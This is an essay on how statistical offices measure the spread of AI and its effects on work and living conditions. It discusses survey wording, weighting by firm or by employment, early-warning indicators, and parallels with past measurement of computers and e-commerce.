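# Measuring the spread of AI and its social effects in national statistics

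## Official statistics and the terms this subject uses

Official statistics are figures that public bodies produce by published methods for anyone to use, such as the unemployment rate, the inflation rate, the size of the population, and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year). A statistical office is a public body whose job is to produce them. Its staff decide what to count and how to define it, collect the information, correct known faults, and publish the results and the method. Since 2018 the US Census Bureau has also asked firms about artificial intelligence, and other offices have since done the same.

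AI use is hard to measure. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 essay for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, found estimates of the share of US firms using AI in 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 per cent. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as AI and whom they asked.

### Who produces which figures

Six bodies come up constantly in this subject.

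- The US Census Bureau counts the population every ten years and surveys households and businesses in between.
- The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces figures on employment, pay, prices and productivity.
- The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles GDP and the accounts behind it.
- Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, sets common methods for the member states' offices and publishes their results side by side.
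- The UK Office for National Statistics does for Britain most of what the three American bureaus do between them.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly rich countries, writes shared definitions, compares its members' figures and sometimes surveys firms itself.

No single US agency has complete data on AI and work. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Goldschlag and Beech, 2026) describes the main US sources listed here, except for one household survey, which comes from a Census Bureau release.

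| Source | Producer | Who supplies the information | Frequency and delay | Questions on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Census Bureau and BLS | More than 65,000 households | Monthly, within weeks | None |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Census Bureau | Panels of about 200,000 firms with employees | Every two weeks, about a month | Yes, since 2023 |
| Annual Business Survey | Census Bureau | 300,000 to 850,000 firms | Yearly, up to two years | In some years |
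| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | BLS | About 16,000 workplaces | Monthly | None |
| Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey | Census Bureau | About 30,000 households in June 2025 | June 2025 results came out in April 2026 | Yes |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics | Census Bureau | Employers' wage filings, through the states | Quarterly, four to six months | None |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Department of Labor | People who claim benefits, through the states | Weekly | None |

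The Census Bureau holds firms' answers about AI and the wage records of their workers, but it publishes no figures that combine the two, so nobody can look up whether firms that say they use AI hire fewer people. Approved researchers can match the Bureau's confidential business surveys with its other records in secure data centres, according to the American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Beech therefore overstates the difficulty a little in calling it nearly impossible to connect a firm's use of AI with what happens to its workers. But the matching is slow and only a few specialists can do it, so it can't give a minister a figure by next month.

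### How an office gets its numbers

A census collects information from every person or firm in a population. It is thorough but expensive, so governments rarely hold one. A sample survey collects information from some members of the population, and statisticians use it to estimate figures for the whole. Administrative data are records that agencies keep for other purposes, such as collecting tax or paying benefits, and that statistical offices reuse.

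Wage records are a useful form of administrative data. US employers file them every quarter with the state agencies that run unemployment insurance. The states pass them to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers and can follow a person from job to job. The files cover millions of people, so they can show small groups that a survey would barely cover. But they lack information the insurance scheme did not need. Most don't record occupation, so a fall in the number of programmers would appear only as a fall in total employment at software companies, which includes accountants and sales staff. They also leave out independent contractors. Data on benefit claims are available sooner, every week, but Beech cites a BLS finding that in some years most unemployed people did not apply.

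Surveys can cover any topic, including AI, but they are prone to several kinds of error. Statisticians draw each survey's sample from a list called the sampling frame. For the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, that list is a register of firms with employees, so the survey cannot include a freelance illustrator who works with AI all day.

A sample is representative when its make-up matches the population's in the respects that matter. Statisticians get close to this by choosing members at random and then weighting the answers. The customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, are not a representative sample of American firms. In February 2026, 48 per cent of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while the Census Bureau's survey estimated that 18 per cent of firms used it.

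Even a perfectly random sample will differ from the population by chance. This difference is called sampling error, and to halve it, an office needs about four times as many answers. The polling firm Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed Americans about AI early in 2026 and found that 50 per cent used it in their jobs at least a few times a year, with a margin of error of plus or minus 0.9 percentage points (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026). The margin is far wider for a small group within a survey. Goldschlag judges the Current Population Survey unfit for tracking programmers aged 22 to 25, even though it covers 65,000 households.

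Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not, and a bigger sample does not reduce it. Only 10 to 15 per cent of firms reply to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Suppose that 18 per cent of all firms use AI, and that 15 per cent of these firms reply, compared with 12 per cent of the rest. The survey would then show that about 22 per cent of firms use AI, even with a sample ten times the size. Weighting the answers by firm size and industry removes some of this bias, but not the part that arises because managers interested in AI are more likely to reply.

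Statistical offices often publish an early estimate from the answers they have and replace it when late answers arrive, which is called a revision. A first estimate might show software companies cutting staff just after a wave of AI adoption, and the revised one might show no fall at all. A break in series is a jump caused by a change in the question or method rather than in what is being measured. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any business function", as its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. The share of firms answering yes rose from 10 to 17 per cent, more than it had grown in the previous two years.

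### Capability, adoption, intensity and effects

What AI can do, who uses it, how much they use it and what effects that use has are separate questions, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

Labour statistics mostly measure AI capability as AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or help with an occupation's tasks. Researchers usually take the task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations, and have people or a language model rate each task. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four exposure categories, from low to very high. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), BLS staff ranked the occupations on each of five existing measures. Three of these rate what AI could do, and two use records of what people did with the commercial assistants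 Claude and Copilot. The staff then calculated each occupation's median rank for each of these two types of measure and grouped the occupations by the two medians.

The BLS says its categories only compare occupations with one another and do not forecast jobs, pay, productivity or adoption. The three ratings also assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and AI has progressed quickly in the more than three years since. The categories also mix two ideas that Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* keeps separate. Exposure is how likely AI is to augment or replace an occupation's work, and usage is how and how much people in the occupation already use AI.

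The distinction between exposure and use matters because exposure predicts use only loosely. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation, and asked which they did and which they used generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images on request) for. Exposure scores accounted for between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their exposure would suggest, which the economists think may be because of modest technical skills and data privacy rules.

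AI diffusion is the spread of AI use through firms, workers and households, in breadth and in depth. The usual measure of breadth is the adoption rate, the share of a stated population that reports using AI in a stated period. The rate depends on both the population and the period. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 per cent, which is the share of workers employed at firms that used AI, whether or not they used it themselves. An "AI adoption" figure therefore cannot be interpreted unless its population is stated.

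Depth, or intensity of use, is how much of AI users' work or time involves AI. In the Gallup poll, half of employed Americans used AI at least a few times a year, but only 13 per cent used it daily. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

Effects are the changes in jobs, pay, output or daily life that would not have happened without AI. They are the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Goldschlag gives the example of remote work, which is common in many occupations that score high on AI exposure. If employment in those occupations falls, the cause may be AI or remote work, and a published table cannot show which.

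Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Some writers also use the term for AI that could have such effects, whether or not anyone uses it. The threshold is disputed. One could judge it by the growth of output, by the share of human work that machines take over, or by wider changes in how people live. These measures can give different results. For example, a country might lose a lot of paid office work while its GDP grew at an ordinary rate.

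### Early signals and wrong signals

An indicator is leading if it tends to move before what a government cares about, and lagging if it moves afterwards. Firms' plans are a leading indicator of AI use. Bonney and colleagues estimated from firms' answers that 22 per cent would be using AI within six months. By early May 2026, when that half-year was ending for the earliest respondents, the Census Bureau's figure had not passed 20 per cent, so firms seem to adopt AI somewhat more slowly than they plan.

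The unemployment rate is probably a lagging indicator of AI's effect on jobs. Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the data on young workers in exposed fields were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). If firms cut hiring before they dismiss anyone, job openings for beginners will fall well before unemployment rises. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, so an early fall in hiring may have causes other than AI.

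An early warning system is a set of regularly published indicators with rules, fixed in advance, for when a change calls for investigation or action. It can raise an alarm when nothing important has happened (a false alarm) or stay silent when something has (a missed alarm). With given data, a more sensitive rule produces fewer missed alarms but more false ones. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (Stepler, 2026) states that the Census Bureau normally tests differences at the 90 per cent confidence level. At that level, chance alone produces a "significant" difference about one time in ten, so an office watching twenty occupations could expect about two false alarms in any period when nothing had changed. Better data can reduce both errors at once. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

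### The calls for better data

In January 2025 the American Economic Association's committee on statistics brought together 40 economists and other experts from universities, industry and federal agencies for a working session in San Francisco. They were most concerned about survey questions that ask only whether a firm uses AI. Because AI features are appearing in search engines and office software, every firm may soon answer yes, and the question would no longer distinguish a company that has rebuilt its processes from one that has not. The summary of the session cites the internet as a precedent. By the end of 2000, 89 per cent of US businesses with at least 100 employees used it for basic purposes such as email, but only 13 per cent used it for more advanced ones such as online sales. The participants discussed asking instead whether a firm builds its own AI, hires outside specialists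 to build it, or buys products that include AI.

They also weighed speed against detail. The fortnightly survey is quicker but less detailed than the annual one. The summary concludes that the extra detail is worth the wait, since AI's main economic effects should take years to appear. That seems right for research, but much less so for early warning, because two-year-old figures come too late.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes two passages on measuring AI's effects, which Pierson (2025) reproduced in *Just-released White House AI Action Plan has they two items*. The first directs the BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effect on the labour market "using data they already collect", so it calls for more analysis but no new survey questions. The second provides for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor to publish recurring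 analyses and plan for a range of possible AI impacts. Beech was still describing the hub as a plan in August 2026.

In September 2025, 40 economists wrote to the labor secretary (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs*, 2025). They asked for better response rates and a larger sample in the Current Population Survey, and for a supplement on AI with questions about entry-level work and training.

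Nine senators from both parties went further on 5 March 2026 in a letter to the Department of Labor, the BLS and the Census Bureau, published by Senator Young's office (2026). They complained that federal data on AI lag well behind private data. They asked for AI questions in the Current Population Survey and for a new cohort in the National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for many years. They also asked the BLS to use its survey of job openings to collect the occupations and wages of people whom firms hire and lose, and to count the hires, job postings and layoffs directly related to AI.

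Goldschlag supports much of this but not the request to add occupations to the job openings survey. The survey reaches only about 16,000 workplaces, and dividing their hires among hundreds of occupations would leave very few in each. He would instead add occupation to wage records, through either tax returns or the states' own filings. Washington state already requires occupation in its filings. He accepts asking employers how many layoffs AI caused, but expects the answers to become less useful, because the longer a firm has used AI, the less its managers can separate AI's effect from that of the firm's other changes.

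The AI DATA Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would authorise several BLS surveys in law and add an AI supplement to a Census Bureau business survey, according to Senator Kelly's office (2026). The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. At the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill and also asked the senators for common definitions, "so that we compare apples to apples".

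## Choosing what to measure

Each question a statistical office adds to a survey takes up respondents' time, so the office has to choose what to measure. AI capability, adoption, intensity of use and effects follow from one another in roughly that order, and a figure's place in the order largely determines what a government can learn from it and when.

### From capability to living conditions

For example, an AI model becomes able to write a sound lease (capability). A company sells software based on the model at a price law firms will pay, and the rules on client data let them buy it (availability). Some firms start using it (use), and after a while their staff draft most leases with it (intensity). Junior lawyers now check drafts instead of writing them (changed tasks). The firms handle more leases or hire fewer juniors (output and jobs). Eventually tenants may pay less for legal work,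 and some law graduates may earn less than they expected (living conditions).

The early links in the chain change first because the later ones depend on them. They are a poor guide to welfare because people's choices at each step can lead from the same start to quite different results. The law firm might pass its savings on to clients or keep them, and the adoption rate would be the same either way. Figures on living conditions cover what governments care about, but a graduate's lower pay would show up years after the software could draft leases, and a recession could explain it equally well.

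Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that output can fall while people become better off. If a chatbot sorts patients accurately and spares some of them a paid appointment, recorded output drops although nobody's care has got worse. A fall in GDP could therefore be a good or a bad sign.

Changes in the tasks people do may be the hardest effect of AI to see in existing statistics. Coyle and Poquiz imagine national accounts for the age of steam. Tables of what each industry bought and sold would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not that production had moved into factories. Showing that would have required counts of new factories and urban textile workers.

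### How offices measured computers and the internet

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity, or output per hour worked, is one of the later things a new technology affects, and it had hardly responded to two decades of spending on computers. Official figures on earlier stages, such as who used computers, were poor too. In October 1984 the Census Bureau first asked a national sample who used computers, and it published the answers in 1988. Until then, according to the bureau's *Who Uses Computers?*, people had inferred the extent of computer use from sales data or personal observation.

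The Bureau had attached its questions to a yearly supplement on school enrolment in the Current Population Survey, and it repeated them in 1989, 1993 and 1997. Kominski and Newburger (1999) explain in *Access Denied* that the main questions changed very little, so the four rounds form a usable series. Over the four rounds, the share of households with a computer rose from 7.9 to 36.6 per cent, and the share of workers who used one in their jobs rose from about a quarter to about half. By September 2001 the share of workers had reached only 53.5 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002).

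Some of the results were directly useful to policymakers. In 1997 fewer than one in four households with incomes below $35,000 owned a computer, but 62 per cent of children from the poorest families used one at school, against 75 per cent of those from the richest, so schools were making up for much of the gap at home. But four readings in thirteen years were too few to give early warning of changes. The Bureau first asked about the internet by name in 1997, when 22 per cent of adults were already using it.

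The first official figure for online shopping came even later. On 2 March 2000 the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent, estimated that US retailers had sold $5.3 billion of goods online in the last quarter of 1999. President Clinton (2000), in his *Statement on the First Estimate of E-Commerce Retail Sales*, called the announcement a "historical landmark". The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index peaked eight days later, so investors had gone through almost the whole internet boom without an official figure. They had relied on private estimates. *Measuring the Electronic Economy*, a Census Bureau paper by Atrostic, Gates and Jarmin (2000), reported that these differed by as much as a factor of ten. Five research firms' estimates of online trade between businesses in 1999 ran from $23 billion to $109 billion.

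The official figure put online sales at only 0.64 per cent of all retail sales, according to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures*. It was cheap to produce because shops already included online sales in the totals they reported, and the Census Bureau only had to ask more than 12,000 retailers to state them separately. But it left out sales between businesses, which the Bureau's later *1999 E-Stats* showed made up most of electronic trade. The Bureau had started with shoppers, where public attention was.

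In a second survey, the Bureau asked roughly 50,000 factories whether they had computer networks and which of some 25 business processes, such as payroll and stock control, they ran on them. It published the answers, which covered 1999, in June 2001. Only half of the factories with networks took or placed orders online, so a survey of online trade alone would have missed much of what networks did. Atrostic and Nguyen used the new data in *Computer Networks and U.S. Manufacturing Plant Productivity* and found a strong link between networks and output per worker. Nobody had asked factories in general these questions before, so they could compare plants with and without networks but could not follow the same plants from before they installed one. Hyatt and Nguyen later objected in *Computer networks and productivity revisited* that most studies of this kind give small businesses too much weight.

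*Defining and Measuring E-Commerce* (Colecchia, 1999), which set out the OECD's thinking, used a scheme from Industry Canada, a Canadian government department. The scheme assumes that a new technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears saturation. At the start, governments need to know about readiness, meaning whether a country has the networks, equipment and skills to use the technology. In the steep middle part, they need to know about intensity, meaning who uses the technology, how much and for what. Near the top, they need to know about impact, such as gains in efficiency and changes in work.

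Offices had put most of their effort into measuring readiness and the least into measuring impact, although people most wanted to know about the possible effects on the economy and society. Every country in Colecchia's inventory counted telephone lines, but she found only two attempts to measure impact. Statistics Canada had added questions about the effects on business processes to an innovation survey in 1996. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had asked about internet use in a survey that followed the same firms from year to year, so researchers could compare internet use with the firms' financial results.

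The scheme is a sensible plan for which questions to stress as a technology spreads, but an office that follows it too literally will postpone measuring impact until the technology is mature. Colecchia herself explains that this would be a mistake, because measuring how electronic processes change a business requires a record of how the business worked before. An office that begins at the third stage can no longer collect that record.

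Most explanations for Solow's paradox were either that the statistics missed improvements in quality or that businesses needed time to reorganise, as they had with electricity. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, also examined a simpler possibility, that computers were too small a share of the economy's capital to matter much. US productivity growth did nearly double, to 2.5 per cent a year, in the second half of the 1990s, roughly a decade after Solow's remark, as Coyle (2025) recalls in *Measuring AI’s Economic Impact*.

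According to Atrostic and Jarmin (2003), in *IT and Economic Performance*, linked records of individual firms showed a positive relationship between information technology and productivity while the national figures still showed a paradox. The first studies of this type had often found no such relationship, perhaps because they had small samples, few small firms and poor data on technology spending. Cause and effect also remained unclear, since plants that were already productive may have been better able to afford new equipment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson have since described the same paradox for AI, and argue that high hopes and weak productivity figures should be expected together while firms are still restructuring.

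### The Census Bureau in 1999 and in 2026

Ron Jarmin, an economist who helped write the Bureau's plan in 2000, returned to the comparison in a talk on 20 April 2026. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026) concludes that "we're in much better shape than in 1999". Between 2000 and 2020 the Bureau built a database that follows businesses over time and another that links workers to their employers. It also improved its methods for matching records, moved surveys online and opened more secure centres for outside researchers. It learned from a survey of management practices that businesses can answer qualitative questions and questions about their plans. During the pandemic it ran short "pulse" surveys whose questions it could change quickly, one of which became the fortnightly business survey that now asks about AI.

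The record largely supports Jarmin. In 2000 he and his colleagues asked for linked data on employers and employees, which now exist. They also noted that statistical offices had almost no experience of asking about business processes, and the Bureau now asks firms which business functions they use AI in. The Bureau had figures on firms' use of AI years before most firms used it, whereas computers were already used in a quarter of jobs when it first had figures on who used them.

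Faster surveys have come with lower response rates. The 1999 network survey got answers from 82 per cent of factories, while the fortnightly survey gets them from 10 to 15 per cent of firms. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the first survey was a supplement to a yearly survey of manufacturers and the second covers all kinds of business, but an office gains little from asking sooner if those who answer are unusual. Coyle is more pessimistic than Jarmin. She describes many statistical agencies, above all the American ones, as "in disarray", and compares today's public with the Victorians, who learned more about steam and railways from Dickens than from official figures. They may both be right, since Jarmin is judging the tools the Bureau has built and Coyle the condition of the institutions that must run them. Jarmin also concedes that surveys alone can hardly establish what AI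 has caused, and calls the evidence on productivity "sparse and niche".

### A test for including an indicator

The example of telephone lines in 1999 shows the risk of measuring whatever is easiest to count. Four questions help to avoid this. Which decision would the indicator change? How soon would it move? What besides AI could move it? How much of a burden would it place on the people who supply the information? The table applies these questions to four candidate indicators.

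| Candidate | Decision it could change | How soon it moves | Other causes | Cost to respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm adoption | Help for firms that lag behind | Within months | New wording; AI features in ordinary software | Low, a few questions |
| Electricity use by data centres | New power stations and grid connections | Early, as operators expand | Video streaming, other computing, more efficient chips | Almost none for national electricity output; some for operators who must report separately |
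| Occupational change | Retraining and support for people out of work | Late | Recession, remote work, trade | None extra, since labour surveys already record occupation |
| Time use | Working hours, care, public services | Possibly early, but offices rarely measure it | Remote work, ageing | High, often a diary of a whole day |

Firm adoption is quick and cheap to measure but a poor guide to decisions. A minister would not extend unemployment benefit because the adoption rate had gone from 18 to 25 per cent. Coyle and Poquiz complain that adoption surveys usually omit the value and type of the AI services that firms use. The surveys are useful mainly because they separate users from non-users, which lets researchers with access to linked records compare what happened to each group. The 1999 network survey was valuable for the same reason.

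Coyle and Poquiz call growth in national electricity output "a useful indicator of AI usage", because statistical offices already measure it well. They cite forecasts that demand from US data centres will grow by between 7 and 18 per cent a year to 2030. National output seems too broad a measure for this purpose. If data centres take 5 per cent of a country's electricity and their demand grows by 10 per cent in a year, that growth adds only half a per cent to national output, which a mild winter could offset. A separate figure for data centres would be better, though a centre in one country may serve users in another. Electricity use can confirm that AI activity is growing somewhere, but a government needs other data to find out whether its own clerks are losing work.

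Occupational change matters for the most important decisions, and it is slow. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by researchers from Brookings and Yale's Budget Lab, reports that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A stable overall mix can hide a change in a small group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11 per cent between that launch and June 2026. A statistical office should therefore publish this indicator by age as well as by occupation, even though the sampling errors will be larger.

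Occupation codes also miss changes in the work people do under the same job title. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a newspaper that hires fewer reporters, uses AI to draft routine articles, and has its remaining staff check and edit them. The statistics show a fall in the number of "journalists and newspaper editors" but not the change in the remaining journalists' work.

Time-use data would show that change, and they bear more directly on living conditions than the other three candidates do. Coyle and Poquiz discuss the economist Ha-Joon Chang's argument that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet, because it changed how people, and women especially, spent their days. AI that halves the time an office worker spends on reports might have a similar effect, and a time-use survey could detect it before output or pay changed. Existing surveys are too infrequent and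 too coarse for this, and keeping a diary is a heavy burden on respondents. A small survey of time spent on tasks at work is still worth starting now. It would not provide any warning for some years, but later rounds need a baseline, and nobody can reconstruct in 2030 how people spent their working hours in 2026.

### Coyle and Poquiz's list

Coyle and Poquiz propose a broader set of indicators, organised around what goes into AI, what comes out of it and how it changes work elsewhere. Coyle names the main ones in a later article.

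- **Energy.** Besides electricity output, they want international tables that trace energy use and carbon emissions across borders, since data centres are often far from their users.
- **Labour-market shifts.** They would add questions about tasks to labour force surveys and link employers' records with workers'. They warn against relying on job advertisements, some of which demand several programming languages for work that mostly involves spreadsheets.
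- **Data use.** The international rules for national accounts now treat data as an asset and value it by what it cost to produce. Coyle and Poquiz suggest asking firms to value their data, or using prices from the data exchanges that some countries are trying out.
- **Agent services.** These are tasks that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, perform for customers or businesses. Spending on software would show that agents were spreading without showing what they did, so the two economists propose registers of AI businesses and surveys of which tasks and technologies take up people's time.
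- **Time use.** They would supplement surveys with records from phones, apps and household devices, for instance to see whether commuting times change.

Coyle adds shifts in the mix of industries and in how firms organise themselves, and admits that few of these measures exist yet. The list is a good guide to what GDP will miss, but some of its measures would be much more useful than others for early warning. Data use does badly on the four questions. The value of data depends on how good the AI trained on it has become, so the measure is partly circular, and firms would have to do laborious accounting for a number that would change few decisions. Agent services do much better. A rapid rise in the share of customer enquiries or invoices that agents handle without a person could precede a fall in hiring, and a labour ministry could act on it. Agent services are hard to define, however, because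 suppliers already use the word "agent" for very different products. A statistical office might avoid the word and ask firms what share of their invoices no staff member looked at.

### Few stable measures or many flexible ones

The reason to keep the same few measures is that warnings depend on comparison with the past. Kominski and Newburger could show that computer ownership had more than quadrupled because the Bureau had kept its main questions steady for thirteen years, even as computers changed enormously. If an office updates its questions every year, its results won't be comparable over time, and its alarm rules will respond to changes in wording. The jump in reported AI use that followed the new wording of November 2025 would have set off almost any alarm.

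But a question that stays the same can become useless. By 2003 Atrostic and Jarmin thought that asking whether a business used information technology was no longer informative, and that what mattered was how the business used it. A question that names a particular kind of AI may go out of date even faster. Atrostic, Gates and Jarmin had faced this problem in 2000 and favoured broad definitions. They defined electronic business as any process that an organisation runs over a computer network, including through devices not yet invented. The Bureau could then see whether firms had moved to the internet from older private networks or directly from paper. A narrow definition would also have covered too few users to give reliable estimates. With a broad definition, though, nearly every firm eventually answers yes.

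For early warning, the office should give priority to stable measures, provided they are mainly about work. Occupation, hours, tasks and the time tasks take were meaningful before AI and will remain so whatever form AI takes next. The office can add one broad question about AI use. Questions about particular products and uses belong in a short module that the office changes every few months, as it did with its pandemic surveys, and nobody should expect a long time series from them.

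Even the stable questions will eventually need rewording. An office can then put the old wording to a random half of its sample and the new wording to the other half, for long enough to measure the resulting break in the series. It should also decide in advance when to retire a question, for example once 90 per cent of firms answer yes, and start asking its replacement before that happens.

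## Asking firms and workers whether they use AI

The wording of a survey question can affect the measured rate of AI adoption more than a year of real change does. Goldschlag's range for US firms in 2025 runs from 9 to 78 per cent. The low figure is the year's average from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey under its old wording. The high figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with help from the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. The two surveys differ in what counts as AI, the period they cover, the examples they give, who answers, and how the results are weighted.

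### Definitions, examples and periods

The U.S. Census Bureau has long asked businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, giving four examples: machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. A florist who uses ChatGPT to write adverts might not recognise what she does in any of these. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the questionnaire for late 2025, names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, but only in a later question about generative AI that was part of a temporary supplement.

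Yotzov and his colleagues gave executives a list of AI technologies: data processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". A firm that ticked any of them counted as using AI. The US rate was 78 per cent for any item on the list and 54 per cent for text generation, so nearly a third of the US firms counted as using AI didn't use language models to generate text.

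A list of technologies raises the reported rate of AI use partly by widening the definition, since many people would not call a warehouse robot AI, and partly by reminding busy respondents of what they use. It does less to correct an undercount that Goldschlag describes. People may answer no because they don't know that their specialist software has machine learning built into it.

The effect of the reference period is easier to isolate, because one survey has asked the same people about several periods. Bick and Blandin's Real-Time Population Survey is a national online survey, modelled on the official Current Population Survey, that gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses a quarter to its questions on generative AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs, 35 per cent had used it for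 work in the previous week, and 12 per cent had done so every day. A survey that asked only about the past week would therefore miss about one in seven of these users, and one that counted only daily use would miss more than two-thirds.

### Who answers for a firm

In a business survey, one person answers for the whole firm. In late 2025, about 10 or 11 per cent of the Census Bureau's respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. The published rates include these firms in the total. Excluding them would raise a rate of 18 per cent to about 20, so they lower the rate only slightly. Mistaken answers may be a bigger problem, such as when a bookkeeper answers no in good faith while the marketing team uses AI all day, and nobody can count these cases from the survey answers.

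Yotzov and his colleagues argue that senior executives know best whether their firms use AI. Staff recruited the executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and paid them nothing, because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors (as many as 80 per cent of respondents, by one estimate). The American and British panels' answers about sales and employment have followed the national figures closely for about ten years. This is good evidence that the panels represent ordinary business conditions in the economy, but weaker evidence that they represent AI use, since an executive who will fill in a central bank's questionnaire every month may also be quicker to try new software. Allen adds that business leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. According to Goldschlag, researchers disagree about whether executives give more accurate answers than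 the people who fill in government surveys.

### Share of firms or share of jobs

Imagine 100 firms, of which 90 have 5 staff each and 10 have 200 each. Together they employ 2,450 people. If 15 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, then 20 per cent of firms use it, but those firms employ 1,075 people, or 44 per cent of the total. The 20 per cent is a firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm once, and the 44 per cent is an employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff. The share of workers who use AI is a third measure. If three in ten people at the AI-using firms used it themselves, the share would be 13 per cent of all workers.

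The American economy is even more lopsided than this example. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of all firms and have 27 per cent of the jobs, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9 per cent and have 56 per cent of the jobs. Because large firms use AI most, weighting by employment makes a big difference.

The 78 per cent figure is weighted by employment, as Allen points out, although Yotzov and his colleagues describe it as a share of firms and Goldschlag's chart presents it as a share of businesses. The unweighted figure is 69 per cent. That isn't an estimate for all American firms either, because small firms were underrepresented. Only 38 per cent of the executives who answered worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees.

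It is possible to go from one end of the range to the other in steps:

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording, share of firms, 2025 average | 9% |
| Census Bureau, new wording, share of firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, share of jobs | 32% |
| Executives, text generation with language models only, share of jobs, November 2025 | 54% |
| Executives, any AI technology on the list, share of jobs, November 2025 | 78% |

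The new wording adds about 9 points, though some of that is real growth during the year. Employment weighting adds 14, and technologies other than text generation add at most 24. The remaining gap of at least 22 points between the third and fourth rows must come from who answers, the two-week limit, the prompting effect of a list, and differences between the firms that agreed to take part. Separating these effects would require asking the same firms both sets of questions.

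### How the Census Bureau reworded its question

The Census Bureau says it originally limited its question to AI used "in producing goods or services" to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. That was reasonable in 2023, when the aim was to find firms that had built AI into what they sold, but these tasks turned out to be a large part of what firms use AI for.

Eurostat's question is much broader. In the yearly survey it coordinates across 32 countries, firms with at least ten employees report whether they use any of eight listed technologies for any business purpose: analysis of written language; speech recognition; generation of text or speech; generation of pictures, video or sound; image recognition; machine learning; AI-based process automation; and machines that move autonomously. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and three others, 2026)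 reports that only 21 per cent of the European firms that use AI use it in production. The most common purposes are marketing and sales (35 per cent), organising business processes (31 per cent) and accounting (23 per cent).

The U.S. Census Bureau had begun working on the problem by early 2025. It tested new questions in cognitive interviews, in which a respondent works through a questionnaire while an interviewer asks how they understood each question and arrived at an answer. Its plan, *Cognitive Interviewing for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, allowed for up to 30 interviews of 45 minutes between January and March 2025, in two rounds of 15 so that staff could rewrite the questions in between. The Bureau gave priority to firms that had already said they used AI.

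Thirty interviews can show that people misunderstand a phrase, but not how much a new wording will change the national rate. A preference for interviewing firms that report using AI also makes it harder to find firms that use it but say they don't. The interviews focused on a one-off supplement about AI in different business functions. The plan left the regular AI question unchanged and provided for only light probing of the regular questions. The White House budget office, which must approve federal surveys, accepted the supplement in May 2025 on condition that the Bureau submit the final questions after testing, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*. In November the Bureau broadened the regular question to cover AI used "in any of its business functions", as the supplement did.

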